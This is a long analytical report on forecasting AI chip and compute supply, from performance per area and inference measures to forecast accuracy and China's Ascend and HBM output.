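A forecast can easily count the gain from extra silicon twice. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin to do six times as many operations as an H100, a factor of 2.4 from a larger area of silicon multiplied by a factor of 2.5 from more operations per unit of area. A forecast that starts from wafers should use 2.5, because the wafer count already includes the extra silicon, while one that starts from finished chips should use 6.

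Performance per area is uncertain partly because the average depends on which chips customers buy, even though designers announce their chips' speeds in advance. Each of the two logic dies in a B200 or B300 is about the size of an H100's. If an H20 die is also that size, then in the sales above, Nvidia's silicon area grew by 1.8 times in the year and its performance per area by about 58%. Excluding the H20, performance per area grew by only 25%, so more than half of the gain came from Nvidia selling fewer H20s.

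The mix of chips can change quickly. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The average TPU shipped was therefore about 20% more powerful in the third quarter than in the second.

Progress also comes in jumps. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that computing power per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. Performance per area may not follow the same path, but it also depends on when new generations arrive. A constant growth factor of 1.35 a year can therefore be accurate over a decade but wrong for a particular year. If the true factor were 1.25 a year for three years, Dean's method would overestimate annual output at the end of that period by about a quarter.

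For 2027, the trend would give an average performance per area 2.2 times that of an H100. Dean raised this to 2.4, assuming that AI would help design chips specialised for running models. Data on factories cannot test this assumption, which is a judgement about AI progress.

### What the unit leaves out

An H100e measures peak arithmetic speed, which a chip reaches only if data arrive fast enough. The H200 has the same logic die as the H100, so it counts as exactly one H100e. But it has more and faster memory, and can produce up to 1.9 times as much text as the H100 with one widely used model, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an essay by the venture capital firm Wing.

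The reason lies in how a language model writes. It produces one token, a word or a fragment of one, at a time. For each token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, along with a stored record of each user's conversation, called the cache. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* works through the timing for Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight Chinese model, on a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. The model's parameters take up 500 GB, and the rack can read 576 terabytes per second. Writing 1,000 tokens for each of B users at once then takes:

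Reading from memory: 868 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

Arithmetic: 0.3 × B milliseconds

With 100 users, memory access takes about 918 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 30, so the logic dies would be idle 97% of the time and doubling their speed would not reduce the total time.

Operators fill some of that idle time by processing other users' prompts, which is mostly arithmetic, so arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth both matter in practice. Real systems also fall short of their specifications by different amounts. In Epoch AI's model, fitted to 111 test runs, Nvidia's chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure also reflects time that chips spend sending data to one another, which H100e leaves out too.

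### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced a second measure, the Inference Performance Index, in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). Inference means running a model rather than training it. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when models work as agents, carrying out long tasks in many steps. The standard request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process (iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). The result depends on the chip's arithmetic performance, the size and speed of its memory, its connections to other chips and its support for shorter number formats.

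Such a long context makes memory size important. The cache in the Kimi K2.6 example would grow to about 8.6 GB per user. Even if the model took up no space, an H100, with 80 GB, could hold the caches of at most nine users, and a B300 could hold 33.

By this measure, the world's capacity grew 4.6 times between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times (Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Most of the gap comes from Blackwell chips, which, according to iXBT, supplied about 73% of the agentic capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of the peak arithmetic. Each H100e of Blackwell therefore counted about 2.7 times as much in the index as an H100e of other chips.

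The 90% range for the growth, 4.2 to 5.1 times, covers uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies shipped, but not about the design of the index, which may matter more. In a check with a newer model, Kimi K3, a GB300 (a B300 that Nvidia sells together with its own processor) delivered only about half the predicted output. The growth estimate would be unaffected if every chip fell short by half, but 4.6 times would be too high if older chips came closer to their predictions because their software is more mature.

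The assumption that the context is already in the cache also has a large effect. Epoch AI earlier modelled requests with 128,000 tokens of input that the chips had to read from scratch. In that model, arithmetic mattered more, and capacity for long requests grew at almost the same rate as capacity for short ones. The newer assumption seems closer to how agents work, since each step reuses most of the previous context. SemiAnalysis also describes very high reuse in agentic work, and reports that long conversations strain HBM capacity.

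The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. Nvidia says the GB300 serves up to 20 times as many agents as the H200 on this benchmark. The GB300's GPU has twice the H200's rated power, so this would be up to around 40 times as many per chip. The ratio is 8 on the Inference Performance Index and 2.5 for 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's figure is the seller's best case, for one model and one speed requirement, but the ratios differ so much that no single number describes a chip's computing power for people who run agents. H100e remains a reasonable unit for training, where arithmetic matters more.

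The gap between the two measures will probably narrow. iXBT reports that chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, and a stock cannot keep growing 4.6 times a year if the additions to it grow 3.3 times. The increase in capacity per GPU from the H200 to the GB300 was also unusually large, and Epoch AI expects Rubin to raise it by about 2.2 times. If Nvidia cuts the memory on later chips to make more of them from a limited supply of HBM, a forecast in H100e would not reflect the resulting loss of agentic capacity.

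### Chips sold and chips running

Forecasts based on factory output count chips when designers sell them, but a chip can't run until it reaches a data centre with enough electricity and cooling. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that, of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running by then if chips start work one quarter after their sale, or about 12 million if they take two quarters.

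The delay between a chip's sale and its use has a large effect on the forecast because the stock of computing power is growing so fast. If the stock triples every year, about a quarter of all the computing power ever sold is less than three months old. The length of the delay is uncertain. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it took only weeks. The full delay may be longer, because Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers to a server maker, some time before a cloud company receives the finished machine.

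A shortage of electricity can delay the use of chips for much longer. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips, because other processors, network equipment, cooling and power conversion also need electricity. The table applies that factor to Epoch AI's rated powers for five chips.

| Chip | Rated power (watts) | H100e per chip | H100e per gigawatt of data centre |
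|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 | 1.00 | 710,000 |
| Trainium2 | 500 | 0.67 | 670,000 |
| B200 | 1,200 | 2.53 | 1,050,000 |
| B300 | 1,400 | 2.53 | 900,000 |
| TPU v7 | 960 | 2.33 | 1,210,000 |

A capacity model can also include power as a limit. Suppose the data centres that open in a year can supply 10 gigawatts, and factories make 11 million H100e of B300s. The sites can power about 9 million H100e of these chips, so the other 2 million have to wait. With the same power, TPU v7s would provide about 12 million H100e.

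A power shortage also gives owners a reason to retire chips that still work, because replacing a gigawatt of H100s with a gigawatt of B200s would raise a site's computing power by almost half. A forecast that assumes a fixed life for every chip would miss any such early retirements.

According to Epoch AI, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Since a chip takes five to six months to make, work on its site has to begin about a year and a half before work on the chip. A new chip factory takes three to five years, so over a longer period data centre builders should be able to keep up with chip production if they can get power. Hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% in 2026 by May, according to Epoch AI. This shows that running chips were scarce, but a shortage of either chips or data centres would raise prices, so it doesn't show which shortage is worse.

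### How much one developer gets

Even a perfect forecast of the world's running chips would be of little use for estimating any one AI developer's computing power, because the companies that own most of the chips are often not the ones that use them. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone has about 25%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent what they need.

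Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025. The last column divides each estimate by the 16 million H100e that may have been running.

| Developer | H100e in use | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
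| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five used about 38% of the total, or 51% if only 12 million H100e were running. The rest went to uses such as smaller developers, open-weight models and the systems that choose posts and adverts on social media. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders can't see how their parent companies divide chips between AI research and other work. OpenAI's figure is more certain because the company has disclosed its data-centre power, which rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025. But it excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which Epoch AI thinks would add around 25%.

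A company can also gain computing power without anyone making more chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100e, a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. No model of chip factories could have predicted this deal.

The growth in a developer's computing power equals the growth in the world's stock multiplied by the growth in the developer's share of it. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 while the world's roughly tripled, so OpenAI's share grew by about half. Dean forecast that the leading developer's computing power would grow 40-fold by the end of 2027, with the world's supply growing tenfold and the developer's share fourfold. The growth in share depends on revenue, investors and contracts.

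But a share cannot grow without limit. Epoch AI gives an example in which two developers start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, their computing power could grow only about as fast as factories and data centres allow, so a forecast of world supply would nearly be a forecast for them too.

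## How accurate have published forecasts been?

Most forecasts of AI chip production published since 2023 have turned out too low. Two 2025 forecasts of the world's total computing power were 10% to 20% too low about a year later, which is close to the error in the data used to check them. A 2023 forecast of packaging capacity was too low by a factor of two or more. Forecasters had the most trouble predicting which part would run short, although a capacity model should do this better than any other method.

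### The measured record

Nobody counts the world's AI chips directly, so forecasts have to be checked against another estimate. The most complete is Epoch AI's sales data, which covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The first three rows of the table use sums of the quarterly figures Epoch AI published in January 2026, and the last row uses the total of 20 million H100e it gave in May.

| Year | H100e sold | Total sold by year end |
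|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 million | 0.3 million |
| 2023 | 1.3 million | 1.6 million |
| 2024 | 5.3 million | 6.9 million |
| 2025 | About 13 million | About 20 million |

The early totals are slightly low, because the data for 2022 and 2023 include only Nvidia and Google.

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power sold each quarter had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. In October, it put growth since 2024 at a factor of about 2.5 a year, down from roughly 6 in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The January estimate is higher because it includes that surge. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by July 2026, so the slowdown may only be a gap between chip generations.

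These rates describe additions to computing power, while most forecasts give the total. The two grow at the same rate only after additions have grown steadily for some time. In 2025 the total tripled, while the computing power added was 2.7 times the 2024 amount. By mid-2026 the total was 2.6 times the total a year earlier. The January data put the mid-2025 total at 12.6 million H100e, and multiplying that by 2.6 gives about 33 million for mid-2026.

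The record also contains errors. Epoch AI says that most of its ranges for individual chips run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. Errors in different chips partly cancel in the total, but a forecast that differs from the record by 10% may still be right. The data include chips once they are delivered and ready to install, whether or not they are running yet, so they should be compared with forecasts of production, not of chips in use.

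### Packaging capacity

The oldest forecast with a clear outcome dates from August 2023. It appears in *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026), which reviews forecasts that research firms made early in the AI boom. The firm, which Bajarin doesn't name, put the industry's CoWoS capacity at about 15,000 wafers a month and expected it to reach 25,000 to 30,000 in 2025. It saw little chance that packaging would still be a serious bottleneck after 2024.

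Bajarin compares this with a January 2025 forecast that TSMC would exceed 80,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, and concludes that the earlier forecast was 2.7 to 3.2 times too low. Both figures are forecasts, and one may be an average for the year while the other covers only its last quarter. The table instead uses the capacity estimates behind Epoch AI's components dataset, and measures the gap from the middle of each range.

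| Period | August 2023 forecast (wafers a month) | Later estimate (wafers a month) | Later estimate ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 20,000 to 25,000 | 35,000 to 40,000 | 1.7 |
| Average for 2025 | 25,000 to 30,000 | About 54,000 | 2.0 |
| End of 2025 | 25,000 to 30,000 | 65,000 to 75,000 | 2.5 |

The end-2025 estimate is also largely a forecast from about a year earlier, but chip sales provide a check that doesn't depend on reports of capacity. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used an estimated 166,000 CoWoS wafers in the last quarter of 2025, or about 55,000 a month. TSMC's lines must have processed at least that many, so the 2023 forecast was low by at least a factor of 1.8.

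The firm started from the right figure, since Epoch AI puts TSMC's capacity at 14,000 to 15,000 wafers a month in December 2023. But it underestimated growth, expecting about 35% a year over two years, while the later estimates imply an average of about 120%. Bajarin blames analysts for not seeing how soon chip designers would switch from a single die to packages that combine several. Analysts who expect a shortage to end also have no reason to expect suppliers to keep building at full speed.

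Other forecasts in the review missed by similar amounts. A June 2023 model put 2027 sales of AI computing chips at $125 billion, but Nvidia's data-centre business took in $75.2 billion in a single quarter of 2026. The comparison is loose because Nvidia's figure includes networking and whole systems. Forecasts of the whole chip industry's sales can be nearly right even when forecasts of AI's part are badly wrong. One from January 2024 was 2.3% too high for 2024, and actual sales in 2025 were 10.8% above it.

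Bajarin, who sells much higher forecasts, chose these examples to argue that analysts had been too cautious. Overestimates of AI demand would have been less useful to that argument, so the review can't show how often forecasts were too high.

### What suppliers expected

Forecasters had reason to be cautious because suppliers were cautious too. Around April 2024, TSMC expected demand for AI server chips to grow by about 50% a year for five years. In January 2025 it lowered the rate to the mid-40s percent for the five years from 2024. The forecast still rose because the lower rate applied to a larger base, as TSMC's revenue from AI accelerators had more than tripled in 2024. In January 2026 it raised the rate for the same five years to the mid-to-high 50s.

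Converting all three to 2028 revenue shows how much TSMC changed its mind. If AI revenue in 2023 is 1, the forecasts work out as follows:

2024 forecast: 1.5⁵ = 7.6

January 2025 forecast: 3 × 1.45⁴ = about 13

January 2026 forecast: 3 × 1.57⁴ = about 18

TSMC's forecast for 2028 more than doubled in less than two years. Its forecast for company-wide sales growth in 2026 also rose, from close to 30% in January of that year to 44% by October.

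These revisions matter because independent forecasters used TSMC's figures. Epoch AI started from the 50% forecast and subtracted expected price rises to estimate that the number of GPUs would grow by about 35% a year. Dean cited the same 50% as a reason not to expect TSMC to expand packaging too aggressively. Forecasts that rely on the same supplier's view of demand are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

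### Total computing power

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large an AI training run could be by 2030. For chips, it used plans for packaging and HBM and growth forecasts from TSMC and AMD. AMD expected growth of 70% a year, which Epoch AI converted to about 60% in units. From these, it assumed that production of GPU dies would grow by 30% to 100% a year. It checked the result against wafer supply, assuming that TSMC and others made 100,000 to 330,000 advanced wafers a month, that output would grow by 5% to 20% a year, and that about 20% of the wafers would go to data-centre GPUs.

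Epoch AI then estimated how much of the total one developer could use. It assumed the developer would have 10% to 40% of the world's chips and use about 80% of that computing power for training. Its central estimate was 100 million H100e, with a range of 20 million to 400 million.

The 100 million H100e is what a single developer could devote to one training run, not the world's total. The same study also uses 100 million as the rough world total needed to keep training runs growing at their historical pace. If one developer has 25% of the world's chips and uses 80% of them for training, a run on 100 million H100e implies a world total of 500 million. The table applies the resulting 20% share to the whole range and gives the growth needed to reach each world total from 20 million at the end of 2025.

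| H100e available for one training run | Implied world total | Growth needed each year to the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 100 million | 1.4 times |
| 100 million | 500 million | 1.9 times |
| 400 million | 2 billion | 2.5 times |

Actual growth is currently near the top of the range. If additions kept growing 2.5-fold each year, the world's total would pass 500 million in 2029. The central estimate looks low so far, although it allows for a considerable slowdown.

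Production growth can be tested sooner. Nvidia, AMD and Google used about 287,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024 and 513,000 in 2025, an increase of 79%. Nvidia's silicon area grew by a similar percentage in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Both are within the 30% to 100% range, but growth was likely to fall within such a wide range. Over six years, growth of 30% a year would multiply output by about 5, and growth of 100% a year by 64.

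Epoch AI's study was also low on a much shorter horizon. With 2024 already more than half over, it cited expectations that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s that year. In the January 2026 data, sales of the H100 and the closely related H200 were 2.7 million.

The AI 2027 compute forecast, from April 2025, is easier to check because it gives a figure for every year. Dean assumed that packaging and HBM capacity would each double every year, then divided by 1.2 to allow for designs that are harder to manufacture. The silicon area produced therefore grows about 1.65 times a year. Multiplying by 1.35 for better chips gives growth of about 2.25 times a year in the computing power produced, and a world total of 100 million H100e by the end of 2027.

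| Date | Dean's total (H100e) | Measured total (H100e) | Dean relative to measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.9 million | 23% higher |
| March 2025 | 10 million | 9.6 million | 4% higher |
| End of 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million | 10% lower |
| Mid-2026 | About 27 million | About 33 million | 18% lower |

Dean's mid-2026 figure is interpolated between 18 million at the end of 2025 and 40 million at the end of 2026. Only the last two rows test the forecast, since the others were estimates of the past or present. The starting point was almost exactly right, but the gap has widened because growth was faster than Dean expected. The total probably passed 40 million around the end of September 2026, a quarter earlier than forecast.

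Dean's estimate of raw capacity was more accurate than the forecast based on it. TSMC's packaging capacity and world HBM sales in dollars each grew by a factor of about 1.9 during 2025, close to the doubling Dean estimated. Output grew by nearly as much as capacity, so the forecast's allowance for harder manufacturing seems to have been too large for that year.

Dean's 2027 figure of 100 million could still be right. It would require additions to double in both 2026 and 2027. If they grow 2.5 times in each year, the total will be about 135 million. AI data-centre spending has also risen sooner than Dean expected. Dean forecast $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, while Epoch AI expected spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026.

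The measured record and Dean's 1.35 trend both come from Epoch AI, so the test is not fully independent. However, the sales data are newer and rest mainly on company accounts.

The fourth forecast, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, extrapolates a trend instead of modelling factories. The 2025 report, commissioned by Google DeepMind, assumes that installed computing power will keep growing by a factor of 2.3 each year, the rate for Nvidia's chips since 2019 (Epoch AI publishes this trend separately). It forecasts that Nvidia's chips alone will be capable of 2.6 × 10²³ operations a second by 2030.

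The conversion to H100e depends on whether the forecast counts operations on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so the forecast could mean 260 million H100e or 130 million. The report's estimate of 3.7 million H100e in mid-2024 would reach about 240 million in five years if it grew 2.3 times a year, so 260 million is the better reading.

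Nvidia had sold about 10.7 million H100e by September 2025, 3.1 times as many as a year earlier. That total would need to grow 2.1 times a year to reach 260 million by the end of 2029. Like Dean's forecast, the forecast in *AI in 2030* has so far been somewhat low.

### Which part would run short

The forecasts predicted total computing power reasonably well but were less reliable about what would limit it. *AI in 2030* doesn't name a limiting component, so the table leaves it out.

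| Forecast | Part expected to limit output | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging forecast, August 2023 | Packaging, but probably not after 2024 | Packaging was the scarcest part until about spring 2025 and was short again in 2026 |
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | Packaging and HBM, with wafers unlikely to bind | Correct for 2024 and 2025, but N3 wafers ran short in 2026 |
| Dean, April 2025 | Packaging and HBM until 2027, then wafers | Correct for 2025, but N3 wafers ran short about two years early |

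The correct predictions were fairly easy to make, since assuming that existing shortages would continue would have worked about as well. Packaging was already scarce when Epoch AI and Dean made their forecasts, and Epoch AI's later data confirm that it was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Neither forecast predicted the move to N3 wafers, which was harder to foresee.

Epoch AI and Dean both had good reasons to think wafers were plentiful. Epoch AI calculated that 2 million H100s would take up only about 5% of TSMC's N5 capacity in 2024. Dean estimated that accelerators used at most 3% of N5 and N3 capacity in 2023, and cited reports that those lines sometimes ran at only 70% of capacity. Dean expected that even if accelerator production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of N5 and N3 capacity by 2027.

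Dean's figure for the combined nodes has held up well. Doubling 3% twice gives 12% for 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that the four largest designers used about 12% of advanced logic that year. Epoch AI's components dataset puts the share at about 10%. Epoch AI groups wafers from the N3 and N5 families into one 3 to 5 nm category.

If use grows by 65% a year and capacity by 15%, as Dean assumed, AI's share of wafers is multiplied by 1.65 ÷ 1.15 = 1.43 each year. The time it takes to reach 100% from a starting share s is:

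Years = ln(1 ÷ s) ÷ ln(1.43)

This gives 6.4 years from 10% and 5.9 years from 12%, so AI would not use every 3 to 5 nm wafer until around 2031. The last column of the table applies the same growth rates to N3 alone, starting from SemiAnalysis's estimate that AI uses just under 60% of it in 2026.

| Year | Share of all 3 to 5 nm wafers, from 10% | Share of all 3 to 5 nm wafers, from 12% | Share of N3 wafers |
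|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10% | 12% | – |
| 2026 | 14% | 17% | 60% |
| 2027 | 21% | 25% | 86% |
| 2028 | 30% | 35% | 124% |
| 2029 | 42% | 51% | – |
| 2030 | 61% | 73% | – |
| 2031 | 87% | 105% | – |

The result for N3 in 2027 is 86%, the same as SemiAnalysis's forecast. The exact match is a coincidence, but it suggests that Dean's growth rates were reasonable and that the mistake was dividing by the capacity of both families. On N3 alone, AI would need more wafers by 2028 than TSMC makes.

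Moving accelerators to a new node can greatly increase their share of its wafers even before any growth. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC made about 400,000 N3 wafers and, by the same method, about 570,000 N5 wafers. If the accelerators that used 10% to 12% of this combined total had all used N3, they would have needed 24% to 29% of the N3 wafers. A year's growth at Dean's rates would raise that to between 35% and 42%. SemiAnalysis's figure is higher partly because it includes the processors and network chips that go into AI servers.

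A shortage also starts well before AI uses every wafer, because phone and computer chips need some of them. Suppose the combined N3 and N5 lines were full in 2025 and AI used 10% of them. If AI demand then grew by 65% a year, other demand by 5% and capacity by 15%, total demand would first exceed capacity in 2029. Counting the other products therefore brings the predicted shortage forward by about two years, but not to 2026.

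The forecasters had most of the information they needed to predict this. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin chips to use N3 and to enter mass production in late 2026. Epoch AI noted that Apple had taken around 90% of TSMC's N3 output in 2023, so one customer could take nearly all of a new node's output. Epoch AI also considered it plausible that Nvidia would outbid Apple and Qualcomm for advanced wafers, but left that out of its main scenario. If the forecasters had set a separate limit for each node and assigned each planned chip to a node, they could have used these observations to give a warning.

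Treating N3 and N5 as a single supply makes more sense over longer periods, because TSMC can convert N5 machines to make N3 wafers. But conversion was too slow to meet the 2026 demand for chips designed for N3.

### Trend lines and capacity models

A trend line takes much less work to produce than a capacity model, so the model needs to offer something more. One test is to apply each growth rate to the 12.6 million H100e measured in mid-2025 and compare the predictions for mid-2026.

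| Method | Growth in a year | Predicted total, mid-2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's capacity model | 2.25 times | 28 million | 13% too low |
| Nvidia trend since 2019 | 2.3 times | 29 million | 12% too low |
| Trend in sales since 2022 | 3.3 times | 42 million | 27% too high |
| Measured | 2.6 times | 33 million | |

The capacity model and the long trend line are almost equally accurate, and Dean's method is partly a trend line. Its factor of 1.35 for better chips extrapolates past progress, and its factor of 1.65 adjusts the recent growth of packaging and HBM. The third rate is the least accurate, even though Epoch AI fitted it to data that included the second half of 2025.

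Forecasts that extend a trend depend heavily on the period used to measure it. Nvidia and Google sold about 0.53 million H100e in the last quarter of 2023. Extending that year's 6-fold growth would have predicted 3.2 million for the last quarter of 2024, but the actual figure was 1.5 million. The long-run rate of 2.3 times would have given 1.2 million, only about a fifth too low. A forecaster had no sure way of knowing which rate to use, but a capacity model would have helped to rule out the higher one, because TSMC's packaging capacity grew by a factor of about 2.6 in 2024 and the Blackwell chips, which could get more computing from each wafer, only began to sell at the end of the year.

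Epoch AI argues in *AI in 2030* that forecasters should assume recent growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason why it can't. It says growth might slow because of shortages of chips or energy, a loss of investor confidence or strict regulation, for example, and might speed up if research is automated. A capacity model is one way to look for such reasons. Limits that are years away don't affect a forecast for the next year, so it isn't surprising that extrapolating growth and modelling capacity did about equally well over that period.

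The methods disagree more about the end of the decade. Dean expected a lack of wafers to slow the growth of chip production from 1.65 to about 1.25 times a year after 2027. With chips still improving by 1.35 times a year, the computing power produced would grow by about 1.7 times a year, compared with 2.3 on the trend line. After three years, the trend line would predict about two and a half times as much annual output as Dean's forecast. No forecast with this kind of capacity limit has yet reached the date when the limit was expected to take effect.

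Forecasters can also use a capacity model to make estimates that they can't get from a trend line, such as how many more accelerators TSMC could make by moving phone wafers to AI. They can also use it to set an upper limit, such as the 200 gigawatts that EUV machines might support in 2030. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI calculated that if TSMC used all its capacity at 5 nm and below for GPUs, the largest possible training run would be several times larger than in the main scenario, though this would require enough packaging and HBM to match.

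For forecasts one or two years ahead, it seems sensible to take the central estimate from the trend in sales and use a capacity model to check whether factories could make that many chips. The check has to cover each node, packaging type and HBM generation separately. If it shows that factories couldn't make enough chips, the model should take precedence over the trend, provided its capacity figures are recent. The 2023 packaging forecast would have failed as a check, because it would have ruled out the amount of computing power the industry produced in 2025.

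## How many AI chips can China make?

Chinese chip designers face the same three limits as Nvidia, but export controls cut them off from most of the suppliers described so far. TSMC cannot legally make advanced AI chips for them, the big memory companies have been barred from selling them advanced HBM since the end of 2024, and no EUV machine has ever reached China. A capacity model for China therefore counts wafers from SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, the dies and memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled, and HBM from Chinese makers that have only just begun to produce it.

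Most published estimates cover Huawei, which Epoch AI estimates produces about 80% of the AI computing power made by Chinese companies. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s (H100e). That is less than 4% of the 23 million H100e it expects from Nvidia. If Huawei's share is 80%, Chinese companies together would make about 1.1 million H100e.

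### Logic dies without EUV

SMIC makes Ascend dies with immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which sharpen the image by shining light through a film of water above the wafer. To print 7 nm-class features, SMIC has to expose the finest layers several times, which slows production and creates more chances for error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

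SMIC's lower yields affect large dies most. Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip, assuming that 70% of the dies work. If defects are spread evenly, a die with area S mm² has a yield of 0.7^(S/137). The table applies this formula to the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main accelerator in 2025, and its successor, the Ascend 950. Each has two logic dies.

| Chip | Area of each die | Dies per wafer | Yield | Chips per wafer |
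|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 77 | 18% | 7 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 137 | 35% | 24 |

These yields are illustrative, since SMIC doesn't publish its actual yields. If defects are clustered (c = 3 in the yield formula given earlier), the yields would be 24% and 39%. Either way, Huawei gets about three times as many chips from a wafer by shrinking the dies, but each chip is weaker, at about 0.5 H100e for the 950 compared with 0.8 for the 910C.

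SMIC seems to have enough wafer capacity to make a million Ascend chips a year. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts its capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and describes these figures as conservative. At 24 chips per wafer, a million Ascend 950s a year would take about 3,400 wafers a month, or 6% to 8% of the 2025 and 2026 capacity. A million 910Cs would take 20% to 27%.

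Huawei's past output is a poor guide to SMIC's capacity because TSMC made many of the dies. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of them through another company, in breach of the export controls. That is enough for 800,000 of the single-die 910B and 1.05 million of the 910C, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by mid-2026, but thought SMIC would have enough capacity by then to replace it. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire (2025) is more sceptical, raising the possibility that SMIC had made few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs.

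### How the memory stockpile showed up in the data

Huawei also stockpiled foreign HBM. The US government announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks in total, including 7 million that Samsung shipped between the announcement and the deadline. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips.

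The same rush shows up in Epoch AI's components dataset, where the "Other" row's share of world HBM sales fell from 36% in the last quarter of 2024 to 15% in the first quarter of 2025, after the controls took effect.

The 36% alone is weak evidence, because the four US designers in the dataset bought 64% to 68% of the world's HBM throughout 2024, leaving about a third over. The dollar amounts are stronger evidence. The leftover HBM was worth about $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion in the third quarter of 2024, then jumped to $2.65 billion before dropping to $0.94 billion.

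Epoch AI compared this with the value of Samsung's 7 million stacks, which it worked out by assuming 16 GB per stack:

7 million stacks × 16 GB × $12 to $15 per GB = $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion

The drop in the leftover was $1.7 billion, at the top of that range. The agreement is encouraging because one figure comes from memory companies' revenue and the other from a count of shipments. But it depends on the assumed stack size, since stacks of 24 GB would be worth $2.0 billion to $2.5 billion, more than the drop. Some of the leftover may also be memory that US designers had bought but not yet packaged, so the data support the existence of a stockpile better than its exact size.

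Epoch AI then estimates how much of the stockpile Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks and that 80% of packages work:

Huawei's stock: 13 million × 16 GB × 0.8 = 166 million GB

Used by the end of 2025: (300,000 × 64 GB + 610,000 × 128 GB) ÷ 0.8 = 122 million GB

Chips the rest can supply: 45 million GB × 0.8 ÷ 128 GB = about 280,000 910Cs

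Memory smuggled in 2025 adds another 150,000. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative because it inferred the figure from unexplained jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung's chips.

### Chinese memory

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, has to replace the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. They concluded that Huawei would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025 unless it found more foreign memory. Without a memory shortage, they thought Huawei could make over 5 million.

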